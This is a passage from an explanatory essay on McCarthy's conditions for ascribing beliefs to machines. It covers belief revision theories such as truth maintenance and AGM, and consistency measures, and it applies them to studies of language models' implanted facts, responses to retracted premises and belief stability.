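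For the third measure, Slocum and colleagues looked at internal representations. Ordinary truth probes mostly classified the implanted facts as true and the facts they replaced as false, whether the implanting was done by prompting or with synthetic documents. A stricter test used a smaller model with 20 implanted falsehoods, 20 implanted truths and 20 facts left alone. The researchers trained probes on all but one of these 60 subjects and tested them on the one left out. These probes identified most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones implanted with synthetic documents. Slocum and colleagues note that a probe's success here doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the falsehood, because the probe may be detecting a quirk of the training documents, which contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary web text.

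Some of the finetuned models showed a belief in one setting and not in another. The model with the false law of gravity used an inverse cube when it solved physics problems, but could identify the law as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated it. Anyone who ascribed the belief to the model without qualification would have predicted its calculations well but wrongly expected it to accept the law in the text.

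## How may a machine's beliefs change over time?

McCarthy's second condition is that new beliefs should come from inference, messages or observation, and that the belief set "should not change too rapidly as the state changes with time".

A machine can meet the demand that its beliefs change slowly without meeting the demand that they change for good reasons, and vice versa. If a memory fault randomly alters one of a booking program's stored facts each week, the program's beliefs change slowly but without good reason. A thermostat may change its only belief several times in a morning, each time with good reason, because it has measured the temperature.

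### How fast is too fast?

McCarthy did not say how to measure the speed of change. One simple way is to compare the belief sets before and after, and work out what share of the sentences in either set are not in both:

change(*s*, *s′*) = (sentences in exactly one of Bel(*s*) and Bel(*s′*)) ÷ (sentences in at least one of them)

The score is 0 if the two sets are the same and 1 if they have nothing in common. Here are some examples:

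| Machine | What happens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat with one belief | "The room is too cold" gives way to "The room is OK" | 2 ÷ 2 = 1 |
| Clock with one belief | "It is 12:00" gives way to "It is 12:01" | 2 ÷ 2 = 1 |
| Chess program with one belief about each of 64 squares | A knight moves to an empty square | 4 ÷ 66 ≈ 0.06 |
| Program with 10,000 beliefs | One belief replaces another | 2 ÷ 10,001 ≈ 0.0002 |

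Nothing is wrong with how the thermostat's belief changes, but it gets the highest possible score because it has so few beliefs. If we include its goal, that the room should be OK, the score falls to two thirds. If we also credit it with 9,998 theorems of geometry, the score falls to 0.0002, though the thermostat works exactly as before. The measure is therefore no use for comparing machines with very different numbers of beliefs.

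Counting changed beliefs also ignores how fast the world changes. A working clock changes one belief every minute and a stopped clock changes none, but we would rather have the working one. For a camera on a moving car, the count depends on the language we choose for its beliefs. Nearly all of them change whenever the car moves if they are sentences such as "there is a lamp post ten metres ahead", but most can stay the same if they give positions on a map. Ascribing the map beliefs is justified only if the system does something with them, such as remembering the lamp post once it is out of view.

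A single observation can also justify replacing many beliefs. Suppose a booking program with 10,000 beliefs discovers that its calendar is a day slow, and has to replace 6,000 beliefs about which flights have left and which are still on sale. Its score is 12,000 ÷ 16,000, or 0.75. Correcting only the date and leaving the other 5,999 beliefs alone would be far less reasonable.

So we can't set a general limit on how fast a machine's beliefs may change, but the demand that they not change too fast still helps us reject bad belief predicates. A chess program looks ahead by trying out moves on a board in its memory, perhaps millions of times a second. If we treat that board as the program's belief about the actual position, we have to say that this belief changes millions of times a second while the opponent thinks. It is much better to say that the program believes one thing about the position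 throughout and is considering possible moves. Rapid change counts against ascribing a belief when no message, observation or inference explains the change.

### Keeping a record of reasons

The requirement about grounds applies to new beliefs, but McCarthy did not say what should happen to an old belief when its grounds disappear. Also in 1979, the computer scientist Jon Doyle published a truth maintenance system, a program that recorded the reasons for each belief and used them to decide which beliefs to keep.

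A simplified account appears in Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*. The system works on items called nodes, which can stand for beliefs, and each node is either "in" or "out". A reason has three parts, (*I*, *O*, *c*). If every node in the list *I* is in, and every node in the list *O* is out, then the node *c* must be in. The list *O* lets the system assume things until it learns otherwise. A booking program could have these two reasons:

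- ({the timetable lists the flight at noon}, {the airline has cancelled the flight}, the flight leaves at noon)
- ({the flight leaves at noon}, { }, passengers should be at the gate by 11:30)

While the program has no news of a cancellation, it believes that the flight leaves at noon and that passengers should be at the gate by 11:30. If the airline announces a cancellation, the program loses its reason for the belief about noon, so it drops that belief and then the belief about the gate. If the airline then says that the cancellation was a mistake, both beliefs return. The program would have kept any belief that had a second, independent reason. The system also doesn't allow circular support, so the program can't hold two beliefs whose only support is each other.

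Sometimes the reasons allow more than one set of beliefs. For example, one reason may support α as long as β is out, and another may support β as long as α is out. The system then tries to stay close to its current beliefs by choosing a set for which no other allowed set requires only some of the same additions and removals. The measure above counts these added and removed sentences on its top line. Finding the closest set quickly is difficult, so Doyle's program only approximated it.

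### The AGM theory

The best-known theory of belief change is more abstract. *On the logic of theory change* (Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, 1985) studies what a change of belief should look like, whatever mechanism produces it. The theory, AGM for short, represents a believer by a set *K* that contains all its own logical consequences. In symbols, *K* = Cn(*K*), where Cn(*X*) is the set of everything that follows from *X*.

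There are three operations. Expansion, *K* + α, adds α and everything that then follows, even if the result is inconsistent. Contraction, *K* − α, gives up α without adding its negation. Revision, *K* ∗ α, adds α and removes whatever it has to so that the result is consistent. These are the six basic postulates for revision:

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | *K* ∗ α = Cn(*K* ∗ α) | The new set contains all its own consequences. |
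| Success | α ∈ *K* ∗ α | The believer accepts the new sentence. |
| Inclusion | *K* ∗ α ⊆ *K* + α | Every belief in the new set follows from the old beliefs together with α. |
| Vacuity | If ¬α ∉ *K*, then *K* + α ⊆ *K* ∗ α | If α doesn't conflict with the old beliefs, the believer keeps them all. |
| Consistency | If α is consistent, so is *K* ∗ α | Only a self-contradictory sentence can make the new set inconsistent. |
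| Extensionality | If α ≡ β, then *K* ∗ α = *K* ∗ β | Logically equivalent sentences have the same effect. |

Two further postulates together require that learning "α and β" have the same effect as revising by α and then adding β, provided that β is consistent with the revised set. Aravanis (2025) explains in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* that the idea behind all the postulates is minimal change, which means that new information should disturb the old beliefs as little as possible.

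For a small example, suppose a booking program believes *a*, "Tuesday's flight has free seats", and *a*→*b*, "if Tuesday's flight has free seats, the customer can fly on Tuesday". It therefore believes *b*, that he can fly on Tuesday. A clerk then reports that he can't, so the program has to revise its beliefs by ¬*b*. We can break a revision into two steps using a formula known as the Levi identity:

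*K* ∗ α = (*K* − ¬α) + α

Here α is ¬*b*, so the program must first give up *b* and then add ¬*b*. It can't give up *b* alone, because *b* would still follow from *a* and *a*→*b*. It has three options:

1. It keeps *a* and gives up the rule. It now believes that there are seats but the customer can't fly.
2. It keeps the rule and gives up *a*. It now believes that the customer can't fly and, by the rule, that there are no seats.
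3. It gives up both. It now believes that the customer can't fly and has no opinion about the seats.

All three satisfy every postulate. Inclusion and Vacuity don't help to choose between them, because ¬*b* contradicts the old beliefs.

The measure of change narrows the choice to the first two options, which tie. If we count logically equivalent sentences as one, we can build 16 sentences from *a* and *b*. The program starts out believing eight of them. Under either of the first two options it again believes eight, four of which it believed before, so the score is 8 ÷ 12, or about 0.67. Under the third it believes only four, two of which it believed before, so the score is 8 ÷ 10, or 0.8, which is a larger change.

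AGM breaks the tie with a ranking called epistemic entrenchment, which orders beliefs by how reluctant the believer is to give them up. If the program ranks its seat count above its rule (the customer's passport may have expired), it chooses the first option. The postulates restrict the ranking but don't specify where it comes from.

AGM's serious drawback as a standard for machines is that *K* has to be closed under logical consequence. A believer of this kind is logically omniscient, and unless we group equivalent sentences, its belief set is infinite, so we can't count the changes. In their survey of the field, *From Doyle to AGM*, Almeida and Casals (2026) point out that agents with limited resources can't use the theory without modification. The usual alternative, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* also describes, is a belief base, a set of sentences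 that doesn't have to be closed. A program can store a finite base and work out consequences when it needs them.

The Success postulate is also stronger than anything McCarthy asked for. He allowed new beliefs to come in as messages, but didn't say that a machine must believe every message. A chatbot that satisfied Success for everything its users typed would believe all of it, even a self-contradiction.

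### Does a believer need its reasons?

Another objection to AGM is that a closed set of beliefs doesn't show which beliefs are reasons for which others. Doyle discusses an example of Gärdenfors's in which someone believes that it is raining, that Oscar wears his hat if it rains, and that Oscar is wearing his hat. She then gives up the belief about rain. She should also give up the belief that Oscar is wearing his hat if rain was her only reason for it, but not if she thinks he wears the hat in all weathers. Her three original beliefs are the same in both cases.

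Gärdenfors answered that the ranking contains the missing information. She believes both "if it isn't raining, Oscar isn't wearing his hat" and "if it isn't raining, Oscar is wearing his hat", since each follows from her belief that it is raining. If she holds the first more firmly, she drops the belief about the hat, and if she holds the second more firmly, she keeps it. Doyle replied that if the ranking contains all the reasons, keeping it up to date must be about as much work as keeping the reasons themselves. Pollock and Gillies argued in *Belief Revision* that theories like AGM can't work, because a proper account has to refer to the arguments that support a belief and to how new information can defeat them.

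The philosopher Gilbert Harman took the opposite view in his 1986 book *Change in View*. According to a review by Feldman (1989), Harman argued that people generally can't remember why they came to believe things, and shouldn't try to, because it would clutter their minds. If we had to drop every belief whose original justification we had forgotten, we would lose most of our beliefs. Harman thought we should give up a belief only if we positively believe that our reasons for it were no good. When we revise our beliefs, he thought we should make the smallest change, measured by the number of explicit beliefs added and dropped.

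Harman drew on experiments in which people kept a belief even after its original evidence had been completely destroyed. *Rethinking the debriefing paradigm* (2012) argues that keeping the belief is irrational even by Harman's own standard, since in such cases people do learn that their reasons were bad. Feldman objects that Harman overlooks a middle position. Feldman no longer knew how he had first learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he knew that his beliefs about prominent politicians were usually right and that nobody had corrected him lately, which was a good enough reason to go on believing it. If he believed that it would be sunny for next Sunday's picnic, with neither a forecast nor a general reason of this kind, that belief would be unjustified.

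A truth maintenance system can also follow Harman's policy. Doyle shows that we only need to give each new belief α the extra reason ({ }, {someone has directly challenged α}, α). The belief then stays until someone directly challenges it, even if its original reason no longer holds. We can therefore record reasons without deciding in advance how strictly to enforce them.

How strongly Harman's argument applies to a machine depends on where the belief came from. A language model's weights don't include a list of the documents from which it learned that Paris is in France, so it would be unfair to expect it to drop the belief when one of those documents turns out to be unreliable. But the reasons for a belief formed during a conversation are usually in the context, word for word. If a user retracts one of them, the model has the information it needs to work out what still follows.

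### Taking back a reason

Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested whether models work this out. In their simplest task, the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. In one example, A scores 7, B scores 9, C scores 5, and B has priority. The model answers B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority and asks again. The right answer is still B, because B has the highest score. In other cases someone else has the highest score, and the answer should change.

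In a truth maintenance system, "choose B" would have two reasons. The first is that B has priority. The second, which applies only while nobody has priority, is that B has the highest score. Withdrawing the first reason makes the second apply, so "choose B" stays in.

Ten models took the test, and all of them answered the original question correctly every time. When they had to answer again at once, they were right in 93.1% of the cases where the answer should change but only 46.7% of those where it should stand. If they first wrote a brief reason, the second figure rose to 74.5%. Park and colleagues also adapted three existing tests, one about keeping track of events in a story (bAbI) and two about logical inference (FOLIO and ProofWriter). The average accuracy of the ten models was as follows:

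| Task | Before the withdrawal | Answer should stand: at once / with reasoning | Answer should change: at once / with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 100% | 46.7% / 74.5% | 93.1% / 91.8% |
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% / 79.8% | 56.4% / 80.1% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% / 53.5% | 81.3% / 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% / 41.2% | 42.3% / 58.4% |

Except on bAbI, the models were much worse at keeping a justified answer than at changing an unjustified one. By the second condition, they changed their answers more often than they had grounds to.

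Results varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. On the priority task, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B was right in every case where the answer should change but in only 17.1% of cases where it should stay the same, which is worse than picking one of the three candidates at random. It seems to follow a rule of thumb that a withdrawn reason means a new answer. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B was right in 96.8% and 91.1% of these cases, respectively.

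Some of the written reasoning suggests how the mistake happens. After the user withdrew one candidate's priority, some models excluded that candidate altogether and chose between the other two. In AGM's terms, the user asked for a contraction, but the models reacted as if they had learned something against the candidate. Some of the errors may also have a more innocent explanation. When someone takes back a statement and immediately repeats the question, it is natural to suspect that the first answer was wrong, and a model trained on human conversation could easily have learned this.

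Telling the models to review the remaining evidence helped only a little. In cases where the answer should not change, it raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points on the priority task and by 3.2 on average across the four tasks. Training on the priority task worked much better, and all five models that received it reached about 99%. But it raised their average on the other three tasks by only two to six points, so most of what they learned was probably specific to the priority task.

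The ten models are all open-weight, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and come from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral and OLMo families. None is a frontier model, and stronger models may well find the priority task easy. But there is some evidence that the beliefs of more capable models also change a lot during a conversation. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that the stated beliefs of OpenAI's GPT-5 shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion, and those of xAI's Grok 4 by 27.2% after reading. Whether these shifts were justified depends on how good the arguments were, which the figures don't measure.

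### Which beliefs are likely to give way?

Park and colleagues looked at what happens to an answer when a reason for it goes. We can also ask how well a belief holds up alongside everything else that the model believes or leaves open. Suppose a model is equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. The belief about Oslo is then more fragile than the one about Paris. To measure this difference, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, define the graded stability of a belief *P* as follows:

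γ(*P*) = the share of the model's other non-disbeliefs *x* for which Pr(*P* | *x*) > *t*

A non-disbelief is any statement that the model believes or has no settled view on, Pr(*P* | *x*) is the probability of *P* given *x*, and *t* is a threshold for belief. A belief has a stability of 1 if its probability stays above *t* whichever non-disbelief *x* we assume. Its stability is 0.5 if assuming *x* would push its probability below *t* for half of the non-disbeliefs.

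To estimate these probabilities, Dies and colleagues trained a probe to sort statements into true, false and neither, using facts, falsehoods and statements about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". They counted a statement as a belief if the probe classed it as true, and set *t* to the lowest probability of truth among the beliefs. For the conditional probabilities, they gave the model sentences of the form "Given *x*, *P*" and trained another probe to classify them.

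They tested 12 open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The newest came out in March 2025, so these results don't cover frontier models either. Probes need access to a model's internal activity, which outside researchers don't have for most leading commercial systems.

The typical model had an average stability of 0.88 for beliefs about where cities are, 0.74 for the meanings of words and 0.71 for what medicines treat. A reasonable believer should score close to 1, because most of the statements within each subject are unrelated. For example, learning that vancomycin doesn't treat some infection is no reason to doubt that pentobarbital treats insomnia. Either the models' beliefs change when they shouldn't, or the probes don't work very well on the conditional sentences. A second way of estimating the probabilities gave scores much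 closer to 1 but put the beliefs in a similar order, so the order is more trustworthy than the numbers.

A model's confidence in a belief, measured by the belief's probability, explained less than half of the variation in stability. Some of the rest was systematic, because the same beliefs tended to be unusually stable or fragile across different models, with typical correlations of 0.23 to 0.31.

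Dies and colleagues then tested whether less stable beliefs move more when challenged. They paired beliefs with similar probabilities but different stability, asked the model whether each was true or false, and challenged its answer three times. The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. But the effect was small, and in 24 of the 36 the margin of error included zero. Stability seems to be related to how a model will behave, but not closely enough to predict what will happen to a particular belief.

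These numbers also may not behave like probabilities. The three sets of probabilities for *P*, for *x* and for "given *x*, *P*" are coherent if a single joint distribution over the truth of *P* and *x* could produce them all. In every combination of model and subject, at most 0.21% of the pairs met this standard exactly, but most came close. Making them coherent would typically require adjusting each probability by about 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for medicines and 0.062 for words. Even such small adjustments could change a stability score, because many probabilities may lie close to the threshold.

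A high stability score isn't always good. As Dies and colleagues point out, a false belief that resisted all counterevidence would be very stable. The second condition requires beliefs to change when, and only when, there is reason to change them, and a stability score doesn't measure whether there is such a reason in a given case.

### What is the state of a language model?

All of this assumes that we know the machine's state before and after a change. A thermostat's state is easy to identify. A language model's state includes its context as well as its weights, because otherwise its beliefs could never change between training runs. Its beliefs may therefore change with every message. They may also change between messages, since Smolin and Wilder found that beliefs can shift while a model reasons.

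This makes withdrawing a statement quite different from contraction in AGM. When a user takes something back, the withdrawal is added to the context, but the original statement stays there, along with the model's earlier answer and the internal results the model computed from both. As Park and colleagues explain, the model has to identify what the user withdrew and stop relying on it. A belief can leave Bel(*s*) even though the sentence that produced it remains part of *s*.

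A new conversation raises a harder problem, because the model can lose beliefs without grounds. Suppose a model has a million beliefs from its weights and picks up fifty more from a user. When the user opens a new chat, all fifty disappear. By the measure of change this is tiny, 50 ÷ 1,000,050, or about 0.00005, but the model hasn't learned anything that counts against the fifty beliefs.

We can avoid this by treating each conversation as a separate machine that starts with the same weights. One set of weights can serve thousands of users at once, and when some of them tell it contradictory things, we don't have to say that the model believes everything it was told. But we can then say without qualification what "the model" believes only when the belief comes from the weights and survives in most contexts. If a system stores notes from one chat and reads them in the next, the notes are also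 part of its state, and it is reasonable to expect its beliefs to carry over.

A model's weights change during training, and some researchers have tried to describe this as a change of belief. Aravanis considers small neural networks whose inputs and outputs are all zeros and ones, so a set of logical sentences can express exactly what the network computes. Each training step then changes the network's belief set, and a distance between the old and new sets measures the change. He shows that AGM-style operations can model the whole sequence, including the gradual steps in between. Nobody can yet write out the belief set of a large language model in this way. But training on documents resembles learning from messages, which McCarthy counted as proper grounds for a new belief. It also seems to produce more lasting beliefs than a prompt does, based on Slocum and colleagues' experiments with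 false facts.

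## How consistent must a machine's beliefs be?

Documents contradict one another, so a language model that learns from millions of them is likely to pick up some contradictory beliefs. In his third condition, McCarthy asked only that a machine's beliefs be "as consistent as possible". He made this a preference because he expected we would sometimes have to ascribe inconsistent beliefs to both people and machines. He hoped a believer could at least maintain "areas of consistency". He also thought it might be especially important to avoid inconsistency in purely analytic beliefs, which are true or false by logic or by the meanings of words.

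McCarthy didn't explain why analytic beliefs matter more, but one reason is that a machine uses them everywhere. A booking program with contradictory beliefs about one flight will mishandle that flight, but a program that believes 12 is both greater than 9 and not greater than 9 may go wrong whenever it compares fares or counts seats.

An ascription can also be too consistent. Suppose the program keeps separate flight lists for its sales and check-in screens, and Tuesday's flight has free seats on the sales list but is full on the check-in list. If we ascribe only the belief that the flight is full, the ascribed beliefs are consistent, but we can't explain why the program keeps selling seats.

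### How one contradiction implies everything

In classical logic, a contradiction implies every sentence whatsoever. Let *p* be "the flight is full" and *q* be "the moon is made of cheese":

1. *p*. The flight is full. (The machine believes this.)
2. ¬*p*. The flight isn't full. (The machine believes this too.)
3. *p* ∨ *q*. Either the flight is full or the moon is made of cheese. (This follows from line 1, because an "or" sentence is true if either side is.)
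4. *q*. The moon is made of cheese. (This follows from lines 2 and 3, because line 2 rules out the first side.)

The argument works for any *q*, so a belief set that contains a contradiction and is fully closed under classical logic contains every sentence of the language *L*. Such a set is useless for prediction, since it includes both "I should sell this seat" and "I shouldn't sell this seat". We also couldn't distinguish a program with one contradictory pair of beliefs from a program with thousands, since both would believe every sentence of *L*.

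We therefore have to give up either consistency or full closure, unless we change the logic. The relevance logicians, whom Lewis discusses in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), change it by rejecting the step from lines 2 and 3 to line 4. They argue that if *p* could be both true and false, line 2 wouldn't rule out the first side of line 3. Lewis thought it certain that nothing could be both true and false, though he admitted he couldn't defend this against people who had called so much into question.

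McCarthy's first condition doesn't require a machine to believe everything that follows from its beliefs, so he could allow a machine to believe *p* and ¬*p* without believing every proposition. But both steps in deriving an arbitrary proposition from a contradiction are easy, and a machine that takes easy steps elsewhere needs some reason not to take these.

### Why put up with inconsistency?

Contradictions can be very hard to find. With 300 yes-or-no facts, there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible combinations of answers. A set of beliefs about these facts is consistent if at least one combination makes every belief true. Programs can often check for consistency without trying every combination, but no known method is fast in every case.

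A machine can also detect a contradiction without having the information to repair it. If a flight is full according to one message and has free seats according to another, deleting both messages loses a true one, and deleting only one may remove the true one. It can be better to keep both until the airline answers a query, as long as the machine doesn't reason from them together.

A third reason is that the evidence may support each of several beliefs that can't all be true. Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, imagined an author who believes every statement in his new book. Readers found mistakes in his earlier books, so he also believes that the new one contains at least one false statement, and he says so in the preface. His beliefs can't all be true, yet he seems rational.

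Suppose the book makes 1,000 independent claims, each 99% likely to be true. The probability that all of them are true is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about 1 in 23,000. The author should expect around ten mistakes. The claim in the preface is about 99.996% likely, which makes it safer than anything in the book. If he believes whatever is at least 99% likely, he should believe all 1,001 statements. The numbers depend on the claims being independent. If the claims were all true together or all false together, the book would be 99% likely to have no mistakes. But a preface like this only needs the errors to be reasonably spread out, and with independent claims it reaches the 99% threshold once the book has 459 of them.

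Makinson's tentative answer was that each belief is rational but the set isn't, so the author must change his beliefs to make the set rational. That doesn't help an author who doesn't know which claims are wrong. In *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012), Makinson accepted that inconsistent beliefs can be rational and looked for criteria for when to keep them. He also concluded that conjunction, the step from "*p*" and "*q*" to "*p* and *q*", is unreliable when the premises are uncertain. Each use can lower the probability of the conclusion, and a thousand uses can bring it close to zero.

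Lai (2025), in *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox*, argues that the paradox arises only because human memory isn't unified, and that an author who could vividly recall all her claims and her reasons for them would have no grounds for the preface. Lai compares her to the author of a book with only two claims, for whom such a preface would be absurd. But if each of two claims is 99% likely to be true, both are about 98% likely to be true together, which is enough to explain the absurdity. Remembering a thousand claims perfectly doesn't make any of them more likely to be true, so a machine with perfect recall but imperfect evidence should write the preface too.

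### Areas of consistency

Lewis said he used to believe that Nassau Street ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He never concluded that all three were true together, let alone that every statement was true. He explained that his beliefs came in overlapping fragments. Each fragment was consistent, and different fragments guided his behaviour in different situations. The belief about the street was in one fragment, the belief about the railroad was in another, and the belief that they were parallel was in both. When he finally put the fragments together, he decided that the street and the railroad both ran northeast-southwest.

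If the fragments are F₁ to Fₙ, and Cn(F) is again everything that follows from F, Lewis's proposal is roughly:

Bel(*s*) = Cn(F₁) ∪ Cn(F₂) ∪ … ∪ Cn(Fₙ)

The believer believes whatever follows from any single fragment. This stops the derivation above at its last step. If *p* is in one fragment and ¬*p* is in another, line 3 belongs to the first fragment and line 2 to the second, and no fragment contains both. Inferences from one premise are always safe, but inferences from two premises may fail, including the step from "*p*" and "*q*" to "*p* and *q*". Makinson distrusted that step because the conjunction can be less probable than either premise, and Lewis distrusted it because the premises can come from different fragments.

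Lewis also mentioned a stricter option, which counts something as believed only if it follows from every fragment. This removes the contradictions but leaves out things the believer plainly holds. Under this option, Lewis would have had no belief about which way Nassau Street ran, even while giving directions.

Fagin and Halpern made a similar idea precise in the 1988 paper that presented their logic of awareness. In their logic of local reasoning, an agent has several sets of possible worlds, T₁ to Tₖ, instead of the single set that Hintikka's agent has. Each set represents a frame of mind and contains at least one world. The agent believes φ if φ is true at every world in at least one of the sets. It can believe *p* in one frame of mind and ¬*p* in another, but it can never believe "*p* and not *p*", because that is not true at any world. If the agent pools its frames of mind, only worlds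 that belong to all the sets remain. If two frames contradict each other, no worlds remain, and every statement again follows from the agent's beliefs.

Fragments can explain failures that involve no contradiction. Stalnaker used them to explain why people don't believe everything that follows from their beliefs, as *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* recounts. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, argues that they account for information that guides some of a person's behaviour but isn't available for every purpose. Lai retells an example of this kind, in which someone reads that bad weather has cancelled afternoon classes, goes to the gym instead, and realises only on arriving that of course the gym is closed too.

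The problem with fragments is that they can be used to explain away any contradiction between beliefs. However chaotic a set of beliefs is, we can put each sentence in its own fragment, and every fragment will be consistent as long as no single sentence contradicts itself. Norby raises a related objection in *Against fragmentation*. The theory predicts that someone will act on a belief when the fragment containing it is active. But if "active" only means that the fragment's beliefs are guiding what the person does, this amounts to saying that people act on a belief when they act on it. We could make the prediction informative by finding out what activates each belief, but Norby thinks we would then have no further use for fragments.

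Norby also argues that the theory's requirements for belief are too weak. Suppose you know that a man's tooth isn't gold, but someone refers to him as "the man with the gold tooth" and you go along with it to keep the conversation moving. In that conversation you act as though the tooth is gold without believing it. If acting on something in some circumstances were enough for belief, you would believe that the tooth is gold.

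This is a good reason not to invoke fragments after the fact, but they can still be useful if we can say in advance what triggers them and if several beliefs switch together. In Elga and Rayo's fragmented decision theory (*Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, 2021), each fragment is a separate assignment of probabilities, paired with the kind of choice it applies to. The two lists of flights meet this standard, since the sales screen always uses one and the check-in screen the other. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, the model that calculated with a false law of gravity rejected the law when it criticised a text. This model may meet the standard too, but we would have to check whether its other beliefs about gravity also switch between those two tasks.

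### Can consistency come in degrees?

McCarthy admitted that asking for beliefs to be "as consistent as possible" was odd, because in mathematical logic a system is either consistent or not. In classical logic, every sentence follows from a contradiction, so all inconsistent sets of beliefs become the same set once we add their logical consequences. To compare them, we have to look at the beliefs before adding those consequences.

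John Grant began to classify inconsistent theories in 1978, and Anthony Hunter and Sébastien Konieczny later developed measures that use minimal inconsistent subsets. A subset is minimal inconsistent if its members contradict one another but would stop doing so if we removed any one of them. The simplest measure counts these subsets. Another adds 1/(number of sentences) for each subset, so a contradiction between two sentences counts for more than one that involves many.

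| Belief set | Minimal inconsistent subsets | Count | Weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| {*p*, ¬*p*, *q*, *r*} | {*p*, ¬*p*} | 1 | 1/2 |
| {*p*, ¬*p*, *q*, ¬*q*} | {*p*, ¬*p*} and {*q*, ¬*q*} | 2 | 1 |
| The 1,000 claims and the preface | The whole set | 1 | 1/1,001 |

The first set is better than the second by both measures, and *q* and *r* in the first set are not part of any contradiction, so we can still rely on them. The weighted measure also rates the preface writer's beliefs favorably, which seems right. If he gave up any one of his 1,001 beliefs, the rest would be consistent.

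These measures depend on how we write the beliefs down. The set {*p* ∧ *q*, ¬*p* ∧ ¬*q*} contradicts itself about both *p* and *q*, like the second set in the table, but has only one minimal inconsistent subset. McCarthy let the observer choose the language, so two observers could give the same machine different scores. We should compare scores only for belief sets written in the same way.

If beliefs come in degrees, there is a more natural measure. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, treat a model's probabilities as prices for bets. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens, and a classic theorem by Bruno de Finetti shows that one exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent, meaning that they break the rules of probability. The largest guaranteed profit per unit staked is then a measure of incoherence, and it equals:

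the smallest *d* for which some coherent set of probabilities differs from the model's by at most *d* on every event

In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's return would be in one range, 0.3833 that it would be in the next range up, and 0.8167 that it would be in either. The first two add up to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the third. Someone who bets a third of a unit on each of the two ranges and a third against the combined range is certain to make about 0.011. Equivalently, moving each of the three probabilities by about 0.011 would make them coherent. A score of zero means perfect coherence but not accuracy, since a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by 150% would also score zero.

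### Is some coherence necessary for belief?

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that a very incoherent believer is impossible. He would say that a belief counts as the belief that a flight is full because of its place among other beliefs, for instance that the flight has seats, that passengers occupy them and that there are none left to sell. These connections are largely logical. If a program lists the flight as full, offers plenty of seats on it and recommends it to people who want an empty row, we have less and less reason to say that it believes the flight is full, as opposed to something else or nothing at all. So a program that contradicts itself beyond a certain point has no beliefs, rather than inconsistent ones. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, similarly hold that contradictory beliefs would undermine the notion of a language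 model as a coherent character.

This argument sets a minimum level of consistency, which may be well below full consistency. Lewis's beliefs about Nassau Street had enough sensible connections for us to identify them, even though they contradicted one another. Davidson could accept this, and Norby lists him among the philosophers who think that beliefs divide into compartments. McCarthy would have set the minimum lower still, since his thermostat has only one belief at a time. That belief gets its content from what the thermostat measures and what it does to the heat. Someone who agrees with Davidson will probably conclude that a thermostat has no beliefs. The argument is more persuasive for a chatbot, because we work out what it believes mostly from what it says.

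Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, ask whether we can demand coherence of language models at all. They distinguish being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she falls short of a standard that applies to her, whereas a toaster is arational because no such standard applies to it.

Hofweber and colleagues' answer depends on how the model was trained. A belief is defective if it is false, and they take this to be part of what makes something a belief. A model that has only learned to predict text has internal states whose function is to match the text, true or not. Since the text contains contradictions, a model that reproduces them is working as trained. If developers then train the model to be truthful, its internal states can acquire the further function of being true. They can then be beliefs,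 and since contradictory beliefs can't all be true, they should be consistent. Hofweber and colleagues concede that human raters can only reward what they think is true, so the connection to truth may be weaker than the argument needs.

They extend the argument to degrees of belief, which they define from a model's probabilities for its next words. If the model gets the question "Is it the case that *p*?", its degree of belief in *p* is:

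cr(*p*) = probability of assenting ÷ (probability of assenting + probability of dissenting)

If the model has a 60% chance of answering yes, 20% of answering no and 20% of avoiding the question, its degree of belief is 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75. They point out that this method doesn't work for a model that lies.

One argument that a model's degrees of belief should be coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability, uses a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce. Suppose a model's degree of belief is 0.7 in *p* and 0.6 in ¬*p*. We can measure its error by squaring the distance of each number from the truth (1 for a true sentence, 0 for a false one) and adding the results. The error is 0.45 if *p* is true and 0.65 if it is false. With degrees of 0.55 and 0.45, which add up to 1, the error would be 0.405 if *p* is true and 0.605 if it is false, which is smaller in both cases. Joyce proved that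 for any incoherent degrees of belief, some coherent ones are closer to the truth in every case. So if a model's degrees of belief are supposed to be accurate, there is a reason for them to be coherent.

McCarthy's condition doesn't depend on this argument, because it applies to the ascription rather than the machine. When a model contradicts itself, Hofweber and colleagues ask whether the model has failed, whereas McCarthy would first ask whether another belief predicate explains the same answers just as well with fewer contradictions.

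### Contradictory answers from language models

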